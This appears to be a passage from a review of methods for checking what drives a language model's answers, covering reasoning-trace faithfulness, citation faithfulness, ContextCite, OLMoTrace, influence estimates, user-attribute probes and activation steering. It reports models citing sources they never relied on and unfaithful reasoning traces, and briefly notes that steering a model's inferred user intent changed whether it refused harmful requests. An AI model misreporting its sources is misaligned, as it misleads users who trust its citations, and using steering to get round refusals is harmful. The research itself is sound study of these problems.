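A model may continue to write reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point in traces by gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on problems from mathematics, logic and science. They cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to its preferred answer after sentence i. The change caused by that sentence is:

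Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest change. In the heat pump calculation, the boundary would probably be step 5, because by then the model has both the pump's running cost and the cost of gas. If the boundary came at step 1, before the model had stated any prices, the calculation would look more like a justification for an answer the model already had.

For gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, the largest change was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's.

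The reasoning before the boundary often helped determine the answer. In many traces, the model was confident of one answer and later replaced it with another, and these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the model often wrote about checking or doubting its result, but the answer stayed the same.

The researchers tested the two parts of the trace by changing some of the numbers in one part and having gpt-oss-20b answer again. They used difficult mathematics problems from a 2025 competition. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

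| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

An edit is therefore more likely to change the answer if it comes before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues' claim that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer seems too strong, since corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers left the earlier reasoning intact when they corrupted the later part, but removed everything that followed when they corrupted the earlier part. And a check that finds no mistake will leave the answer unchanged, even if it would have caught one.

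Cutting a trace after every sentence takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained probes to recognize from the activations when the model had settled on its final answer. On the type of mathematics problem used for training, stopping when the probe detected this saved 35% to 55% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy. Gemma's probe triggered too early in 16% of traces and missed the point where the model settled in 25%, while Qwen's triggered too early in 2% and never missed it.

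The success of these probes suggests that activations can show that an answer is settled before the text shows it. Several paragraphs of rechecking in the trace are therefore weak evidence that the answer has passed a serious test.

### How influence changes along the trace

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps influence a model's answer. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and recorded how strongly the model still favored the correct answer. They call their measure normalized logit difference decay (NLDD). Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

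- margin = (score of the correct answer − score of the best wrong answer) / S
- NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / |original margin|

S adjusts for differences in how spread out models' scores are. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A negative NLDD means the model favors the correct answer more after the corruption.

The researchers tested three models from 2024, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, on matching brackets, simple logic and school mathematics. Influence was greatest 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and then dropped sharply. In the mathematics problems, it peaked at step 5 of 6. Any step after the peak had to have less influence, because the researchers were looking for the step with the most. The last step of a six-step calculation may also just restate a result that earlier steps determined.

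Gemma 2 answered 99% of the logic problems correctly, but its average NLDD was −52.5, so corrupting the reasoning made it favor the correct answer more. On the same problems, Llama 3.1 had an average NLDD of 84.3. Two models can therefore write similar explanations and answer equally well while relying on their reasoning to very different degrees.

### The bias from scoring only correct answers

Ye and colleagues used only traces that led to correct answers, so that they wouldn't confuse unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did the same and also required the right format, which excluded 130 of the 250 runs by their smaller model. But a model may rely on its reasoning to a different degree when it gets the answer wrong.

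Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate the resulting bias. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit to the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The score for correct answers differs from the score for all answers by:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

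Cov is the covariance, which is positive when edits work more often on correct answers than on incorrect ones. P(C = 1) is the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Original answer | Questions | Edits that work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% |

A researcher who scored only the correct answers would report 80% instead of 68%. The formula gives the same 12-point gap. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing this by 0.60 gives 0.12.

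In real tests, the gap was 7.4 points for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems and also positive for the three other models. A likely cause is that harder problems make models worse at both answering and following edits, so keeping only correct answers selects for easier problems. The number of operations in a problem accounted for less than half (42.8%) of GLM-5.3's gap.

Shortcuts can also bias the score. If a model remembers an answer, the answer counts as correct even though the written calculation didn't contribute to it. Pan and Pan show that under some conditions this could reverse the ranking of two models, but they detected no shortcuts in their main experiments, so they couldn't test the prediction there.

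They recommend including every trace, which requires knowing what the answer should become after each edit. A program can calculate this for arithmetic, but most questions in ordinary language have no unique answer after an edit. For those questions, they recommend stating which answers the score covers.

This bias matters to anyone who wants to correct a model's wrong answers. In the invented example, edits work on only 50% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% of all answers and the 80% a researcher might report.

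### How an incomplete trace can still be useful

Nwadike and colleagues argue that the response to unfaithful traces should be to measure and improve faithfulness, not to ignore traces altogether. They cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who criticize tests that expect a trace to mention every influence on the answer. A trace can help produce an answer without listing everything that influenced it. A hint can affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned there, for example by leading the model to choose a lower electricity price in its reasoning.

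Another argument concerns problems that are too hard to solve without written steps. A model performs a limited number of successive operations to compute each token. Some problems need more, and the model can't determine in advance how many. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them, so it can take as many steps as the problem requires. In theoretical work that Nwadike and colleagues cite, an idealized model that writes a given number of tokens can carry out any computation with that number of steps.

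If a problem is hard enough, the model therefore has to do at least some of the work in its trace, so someone reading the trace has a better chance of finding the step that went wrong. The trace may still leave things out, and some sentences may not mean what they appear to mean. The argument is also weaker for easy questions. A capable model may be able to do most of a six-step heat pump calculation without writing it down.

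The argument also does not apply to every kind of influence. A model can lean toward an answer because the user seems to want it without doing a long calculation, so this influence can easily be missing from the trace. The hint studies mostly test influences of this kind, which helps explain how a trace can be essential to a difficult calculation and still not show why the model favored one option.

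Even an unfaithful trace can show that the model wrote down the wrong price, 0.20. But the trace may not show where that number came from, and if the user asks, the model could cite a source it never used.

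## Tracing an answer to its sources

The wrong price of 0.20 could have come from a web page in the context or from a training text. To investigate without relying on the model's own explanation, the user can check the page the answer cites, remove a document from the context and see whether the answer changes, or search the training texts if they are public.

### What a citation shows

Many chat products search for relevant passages, add them to the context and put links next to sentences in the answer. The model may write the citations along with the answer, or the software may look for matching passages afterward. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system of the second kind. Its citation step reduced the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 but couldn't change the finished answer.

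*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the document to produce it. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The model may have used the page, or it may have already known the answer and picked a page that agreed. The reader sees the same sentence and link either way. Even a correct and faithful citation can support a false statement, for example when the model takes an outdated figure from the page it cites.

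Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations by taking short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built to cite documents, and adding them to other documents. When the model repeated a phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates the result, because the figure is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation, and the model may have used some of those phrases.

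Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it was following the passages, and if it repeated the original, it was relying on memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of claims from memory still had a citation.

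These rates depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5 7B relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false value, the value from memory and a note that the source seemed wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard automatic check for whether a passage supports a claim couldn't distinguish claims based on the passage from those the model made from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But the passages in this test had been edited to contradict any claim from memory, and a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the result partly reflects a weak checker. With unedited passages, though, even a perfect check of support couldn't show whether the model had used the passage.

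### How accurate citations are

Measured citation accuracy varies widely between products and tests. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations in three AI search engines were accurate. It also tested deep research modes, which run many searches and write a long report. GPT-5's version had 79.1% citation accuracy and left 12.5% of its statements unsupported, while the worst system in the comparison left 97.5% unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It adds that such tests don't usually check whether the cited web addresses exist.

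Invented references seem to be less of a problem than they were. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on finding studies for medical questions. Completely fabricated references were relatively rare and came only from Claude, but all three models got details of references wrong. On average, a single response found only 39.2% of the studies in expert reviews. A list of real sources can therefore still omit an important one, such as a newer electricity tariff.

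*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. Cited pages supported many of the claims, but a "non-trivial fraction" matched only pages that the search had returned and the answer hadn't cited. Claims that matched neither kind of page were often inaccurate. In the heat pump example, the page that supplied 0.20 might not be among the links.

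Sometimes a model answers without searching the web, so it has no search results to cite. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Searching didn't always help. On the prompts for which Claude chose to search, its answers scored 3.29 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.41 when it answered the same prompts without search.

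Deep research systems can lose track of a source as information passes from one model to another. Typically, a searcher summarizes pages, a researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each model's output against its input and distinguished four kinds of error. The examples apply these categories to the heat pump question.

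| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give no price, but the report says 0.20 |
| Reliance on uncited input | The report takes 0.20 from a note that names no source |
| Uncited output | The note cites a page for 0.20, but the report drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The report calculates the running cost from two pages and cites one |

Researchers tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for the component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarized several documents together. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and about 31% of its errors were hallucinations. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it extracts from the sources instead of notes, led to a 5% increase in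 the share of claims supported by their citations.

Summaries can also make citations look more accurate than they are. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested a system that shortens passages before the model reads them. The system's citations scored 0.86 for precision when checked against the summaries, but 0.12 against the original text. The size of this gap is uncertain because both scores come from an automatic checker that also helped locate the original passages. A user should still open the original page, because the summary may have introduced a mistake.

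### ContextCite step by step

Context attribution estimates which parts of the context made the model write a statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing sources and measuring the effect:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as documents or sentences.
2. Pick a random subset of the sources to keep and delete the rest.
3. Without generating a new answer, calculate the probability that the model would write the original statement from the remaining context.
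4. Repeat this with other random subsets, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources were present. Each source's weight in this model is its score.

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line. ContextCite therefore converts each probability p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no such limits. With vᵢ equal to 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, the linear model is:

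predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example from the paper, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose the model has written "Electricity costs 0.20 per kWh". Its context contains an old web page listing 0.20, the user's bill showing 0.30, and a page about grants. Three sources have only eight possible subsets, so we can try them all. The probabilities in this example are invented.

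| Sources kept | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | −2.0 |
| Grants | 13% | −1.9 |
| Bill | 5% | −3.0 |
| Bill and grants | 5% | −2.9 |
| Web page | 88% | 2.0 |
| Web page and grants | 89% | 2.1 |
| Web page and bill | 73% | 1.0 |
| All three | 75% | 1.1 |

Adding the old web page always raises the logit by 4, adding the bill lowers it by 1, and adding the grants page raises it by 0.1. An ordinary linear fit gives exactly these weights. A LASSO penalty that shrinks each weight toward zero by up to 0.2 leaves 3.8 for the old web page, −0.8 for the bill and 0 for the grants page. The old web page is responsible for the price in the answer. The bill makes that price less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. If the user removes the old web page, the probability of the answer 0.20 falls from 75% to 5%.

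Using random subsets helps when sources repeat each other. Suppose two old pages list 0.20, and either one alone can raise the logit from −2 to 2. Deleting one page changes nothing, so a method that removes one source at a time would give both a score of zero. Across all subsets, each page raises the logit by 4 when the other is absent and by nothing when it is present, so an ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of 2.

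A source's score depends on which statement the user selects, because ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed. If the user selects "the pump saves 100 a year", the text before it still contains the price of 0.20 even when the web page is deleted, so the page could get a score near zero although the saving depends on that page.

In tests with two small open-weight models, ContextCite matched or outperformed methods based on attention, text similarity and removing one source at a time. When a document contained hidden malicious instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

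### Faster attribution and what deletion misses

ContextCite has to run the model many times for every statement, and some other methods have the same problem. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores documents with Shapley values, which average a document's effect over all possible subsets of the others. For 20 documents, an exact calculation would need about a million subsets, so the method uses 200 samples instead.

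*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a method called AT2 to reduce the computation needed. Average attention is an unreliable guide to influence, but some attention heads are much more informative than others, so AT2 learns a weight for each head. It learns these weights from 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. It then scores each source by the weighted sum of the attention the source receives. Scoring takes less than half the time of one run and is about as accurate as methods that make many deletions.

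AT2 can also link an answer to sentences in the reasoning trace. In the heat pump example, it could connect the saving of 100 to step 3, and the user could then trace the price in that step to the web page.

Deleting a source doesn't always show where a claim came from. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to identify claims the model made from memory, it scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it wasn't designed for this task. If the model has memorized a value of 0.20 and a page also lists it, deleting the page may change little, whether or not the model had used it. Changing the page's value to 0.25 makes the answer depend on which source the model uses.

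The best methods in that comparison, which averaged 0.79, compare the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages. But this mostly detects what the model can already produce without the passages. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values that way, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method isn't accurate enough to flag individual claims for users.

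### OLMoTrace and matching text

If the price wasn't in the context, the model may have learned it in training. OLMoTrace searches the training data of AI2's OLMo models for exact matches with an answer. For the largest model it covers, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
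2. Keep those that are long and contain uncommon words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps up to 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the software has sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The user can click on a highlighted stretch, read the training documents that contain it and often open the original web page. In one example, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can read the same statement in context in a training document.

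Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer, or even that it supports it. In another of their examples, OLMo calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same calculation appears in its training data. The model may have memorized the calculation or learned the general method from thousands of other problems. Similarly, a document containing "electricity costs 0.20 per kWh" might be one of many that give that price, or the phrase might come from a sentence saying that the figure is out of date.

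The true source may also not match the answer word for word. If the model learned the price from a page that says "20 cents a unit", OLMoTrace won't link the answer to that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in code. Renaming variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

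### Estimating influence from training data

An influence estimate asks how the answer would change if a document had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every document. Researchers therefore use an approximation based on gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights would affect its predictions:

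influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

g is the gradient for each text. A document scores highly if learning from it would make the answer more probable. H describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the model's other weights, and calculating it takes a large part of the computation.

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one prompt with a one-billion-parameter model. At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take more than three and a half years.

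They also compared these estimates with BM25, the word-overlap score OLMoTrace uses for ranking. On average, only 11% of the top 100 documents were the same under both methods, so the documents that share the most words with an answer are often not those with the highest estimated influence. Anders and colleagues suggest using word overlap to find candidates and influence estimates to rank them. This saves a lot of computation, but it misses influential documents that share few words with the answer.

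Estimates of which training texts influenced an answer may be wrong. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates by removing the sentences about certain facts from the training data and retraining small models. They used only facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, so they knew which texts had mattered. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%.

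Many of the other sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact indirectly, so they aren't necessarily errors. But someone asking about the price of electricity could get a list of texts about electricity that never mention 0.20. The tests used models with a 2019 design, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and larger models may behave differently.

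Newer methods start from the answer and work back to the training texts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make its answer more or less probable, then measure which training texts it predicts differently. They report better results than earlier methods. But the choice of method can affect which documents appear responsible, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that best suits their claim. This could matter in a dispute over whether a company owes a writer for using their work.

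### What each method requires

| Method | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a citation | Whether a page supports the statement | The original page |
| Changing a value in a source | Whether the answer follows that source | Several answers and a source the user can edit |
| ContextCite | Which sources make the statement more probable | Usually 32 or more model runs, with probabilities |
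| AT2 | Roughly the same as ContextCite | Attention weights and one-time training for each model |
| OLMoTrace | Which training texts contain the same words | The full training data and a searchable index |
| Influence estimates | Which training texts may have affected the answer | Training data, model weights and a lot of computation |

People using commercial chat products normally have access to only the first two. Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't provide the probabilities their method needs. OLMoTrace and influence estimates can't be used when the training data is private, which is why *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) covers mainly OLMo and Llama models.

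Changing a value by hand is easy. The user can paste the text of the old web page into a new conversation, change 0.20 to 0.22 and ask the same question several times, with web search off if possible. If the answers use 0.22, the model takes the price from the page. If they still use 0.20, the price comes from somewhere else, even if the answers cite the page. A small change is best, because the models Abbas and colleagues tested relied on memory more often when the new value was far from the original.

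## Reading and adjusting a model's internal state

A model's answer can depend on what it has inferred about the user as well as on its sources. A model that has inferred that the user is a wealthy homeowner might recommend a more expensive heat pump, even if nobody has mentioned money. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for such inferences in the activations and change them.

### The Harvard dashboard

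*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype chat window with a panel beside it that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The user can set an estimate to 100% or 0%, and the model then generates a new answer. TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from 2023.

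The percentages come from linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of 5,120 activations at one token, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model play such users in 13,900 conversations. They ended each conversation with the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at that point.

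For the controls, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. When the user changes a guess, the software adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations in ten layers. To test this, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each question, with opposite settings. They counted a change as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which setting.

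| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probes | Successful changes, control probes | Successful changes, reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The probes that read an attribute best were not the best ones for changing it. Changing an attribute sometimes affected the model's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

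In the user study, 19 people asked for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each used an ordinary chat, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They strongly wanted to see the panel (6.11 out of 7) and use the controls (6.00). Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One man had asked for a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the model cut it to 8 days when he set his status to low. Five people were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, and seven were concerned about privacy.

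After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A panel that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

The panel can be wrong about a user and still correctly show what the model assumes about them. It identified one man as a woman, for example, and the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. Comparing the panel with users' real attributes therefore can't establish whether it shows the model's assumptions accurately.

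### Whether a probe shows more than the text does

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalyzed the dashboard's probes and found that their accuracy may come from the text of the conversations alone. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words or characters, with no access to the model's activations, predicted the same four attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. Every reading probe's accuracy was within this classifier's margin of error. The role-played users were written to reveal their attributes, so the task was easy for any method. Garg concludes that the accuracy figures don't show whether the model represents these attributes internally.

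Garg calls the text classifier's score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling. A probe's contribution is then:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In another study that Garg reanalyzed, researchers trained probes to recognize true statements using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The text classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. Since the maximum score is 1, the probes achieved 0.48 of a possible 0.51 improvement over the classifier, a ratio of 0.94. The activations therefore contained much information that the classifier couldn't get from the wording.

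The dashboard's controls provide separate evidence, because changing the activations changed the model's answers. But this shows only that the model responds to the added direction. The model may not have been using that direction to represent its user before the researchers added it.

Probes trained on artificial cues also tend to fail on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, 2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama 3.1, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations. A panel based on such probes could therefore do very well in testing but often be wrong in everyday use.

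Asking a model what it has guessed about a user is a poor substitute for reading its internal state. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked the reasoning model Kimi K2.6 to identify users' attributes from their conversations. Except for gender and English proficiency, the model did no better than always naming the most common group. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat that baseline in some of the later layers. The paper used different models for the two methods, so the comparison isn't direct.

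### Rewriting the model's guesses

Holmov and colleagues avoid role-played users by training on what the model itself guesses during natural conversations:

1. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation and record the probability it gives each option.
2. A learned table of numbers, A, compresses the activations at the end of the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128.
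3. A second table, B, turns the 128 numbers into a change to the activations of another copy of the model, which sees the questions but not the conversation.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the original.

The copy receives information about the conversation only through the 128 numbers, so they have to contain the guesses about the user. Researchers can read the guesses from these numbers, or edit the numbers to change what the model assumes about the user. In the paper's example, changing the inferred income from middle to low led to cheaper travel suggestions.

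With Llama 3.1 8B, this method changed the targeted guess 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the original activations and 13% for a random change. But it also changed 37% of the guesses about other attributes. A user who corrects the model's guess about their income might unknowingly change its guess about their education, and therefore how detailed the answer is.

One of the 13 attributes in this study was the user's intent. Changing the inferred intent affected whether the model refused the same harmful request. A public dashboard with this control could therefore help people get around refusals, which gives companies a reason not to offer one.

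Another display shows the chatbot's own predicted personality. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before the chat began, about half saw a chart of traits, such as empathy and flattery, predicted from the model's activations. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others and ended up with similar chatbots.

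The evidence that the chart increased trust is weak, although the paper's abstract reports a significant increase. The group with the chart reported more trust afterward (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13), but trust had changed by about the same amount in both groups since the start. Greater trust might not have been justified anyway, because the chart's measure of a tendency to make things up was the least reliable of its eight measures in the researchers' validation.

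### How activation steering works

The dashboard's controls are an example of activation steering. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h at each new token with:

h + αv

v is the direction and α is the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual way to find v, which is to subtract the activations for one kind of text from those for its opposite. An early method used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later methods average over many pairs, which makes the direction more reliable. For each behavior in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), researchers combined five prompts that encourage the behavior and five that discourage it with 20 questions each, giving 200 examples.

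Suppose a model has only two activations per token. They average (2, 5) in replies that press the user to buy a heat pump and (1, 2) in neutral replies, so the difference, v, is (1, 3). If the activations at the current token are (4, 1), adding v at a strength of −0.5 changes them to (3.5, −0.5), which moves the model away from pressing the user to buy. A strength of 0.5 would move it toward doing so.

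The right strength, α, depends on the model. If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used strengths of up to 2 for a Llama model and up to 4 for a Qwen model. The same direction can also have different effects on different questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a direction that worked on some inputs failed or had the opposite effect on others. A slider labeled "less sales pressure" could therefore increase the pressure in some conversations.

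### Side effects on the writing

Adarsh and colleagues measured what else changes when someone steers a model. They steered three open-weight models toward and away from 11 behaviors, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features of the writing. The researchers kept only features on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed reasonably well with a human rater, though agreement on most was only moderate.

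Each combination of model, behavior and feature was tested separately, and 86% of the 495 tests showed a significant change. The table shows how often each feature changed significantly in its more common direction.

| Feature | Usual effect of steering | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | More | 94% |
| Contradiction | More | 91% |
| Metaphor | More | 76% |
| Repetition | More | 61% |
| Evidence for claims | Less | 49% |
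| Formality | Less | 46% |

The last two effects were inconsistent, with evidence increasing in 33% of tests and formality in 30%. Reasoning depth usually rose in Qwen and fell in Llama and Gemma. A user who steers a model away from flattery might therefore get a more balanced recommendation with fewer figures to support it.

The researchers tried to repair this by adding a second direction for the affected feature:

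h + αv + sβd

Here d is the direction for a feature such as formality, β is the strength of the correction, and s is +1 to restore the feature or −1 to remove it. The correction returned the feature to its original level in 78% of cases, and in about 93% of those cases the steered behavior remained. Restoring lost reasoning depth succeeded less often (63%) than removing excess depth (96%).

These rates are probably higher than a user would get. The researchers selected answers in which steering had moved a feature from one end of the scale to the other, and they tried increasing strengths until one worked. A user with a single question wouldn't have the unsteered score to aim for. Of the 484 successful repairs the researchers read, 74% were free of obvious defects and 16% contained repetition.

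### Smaller interventions

A different approach is to disturb the model as little as possible in the first place. In September 2026, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, introduced MISVO, a method that works out a separate direction for each position in the answer. It changes only the activations just before the model calculates its token probabilities. A separate model or program scores each answer, and MISVO searches for the directions u that maximize:

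average score − λ · ½ Σ uₜᵀFₜuₜ

The second part is a penalty weighted by λ. F measures how much a change at position t would alter the token probabilities, since changes of the same size can have very different effects. Raising every token's score by the same amount adds no penalty because the probabilities stay the same, while a small change that makes an unlikely word the most likely adds a large one.

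The table shows results for a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 prompts. Deviation measures how far the token probabilities moved from the original model's.

| Method | Score of best answer | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, an earlier method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 ordinary answers | 8.89 | none |
| Penalty on the size of the change | 8.39 | 0.9 |

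MISVO scored highest and deviated less than a third as much as unpenalized steering. Entesari and colleagues report that it had the highest average score in six of seven tests with different models and tasks, though in one of the six it tied with picking the best ordinary answer. On the preference task, including the test in the table, the same model guided the search and graded the results, so the gains may partly reflect that model's quirks. The researchers also didn't check features such as ambiguity or use of evidence. MISVO generates at least 256 answers per prompt, so it is a slow way to adjust a chat.

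Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, use a probe to choose between sentences instead of changing the activations. They trained probes to predict, partway through a reasoning trace, how the model would eventually behave. Linear probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. The model writes several possible next sentences, the probe scores each one, and the software keeps the sentence most likely to lead to the wanted behavior. This resembles the on-policy replacements in *Thought Branches*, except that it selects sentences by probe score instead of searching for a particular meaning.

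One test used online posts by people other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Qwen3-14B sided with the writer 69.8% of the time normally and 33.3% with this method. For a small version of DeepSeek R1, the rate fell from 69.7% to 13.8%, although 8% of its answers didn't follow the required format. With the same probe, someone who has said they want a heat pump might get a more critical answer.

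Kortukov and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary activation steering on the DeepSeek model, using strengths that left at least 90% of the answers usable. By a standard statistical measure, activation steering made the text less natural in 9 of 12 cases, while their method did so in 1 of 12. With gpt-oss-20b, activation steering made nearly all the answers unusable for three of six behaviors but had a stronger effect on the other three.

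### Attribution graphs

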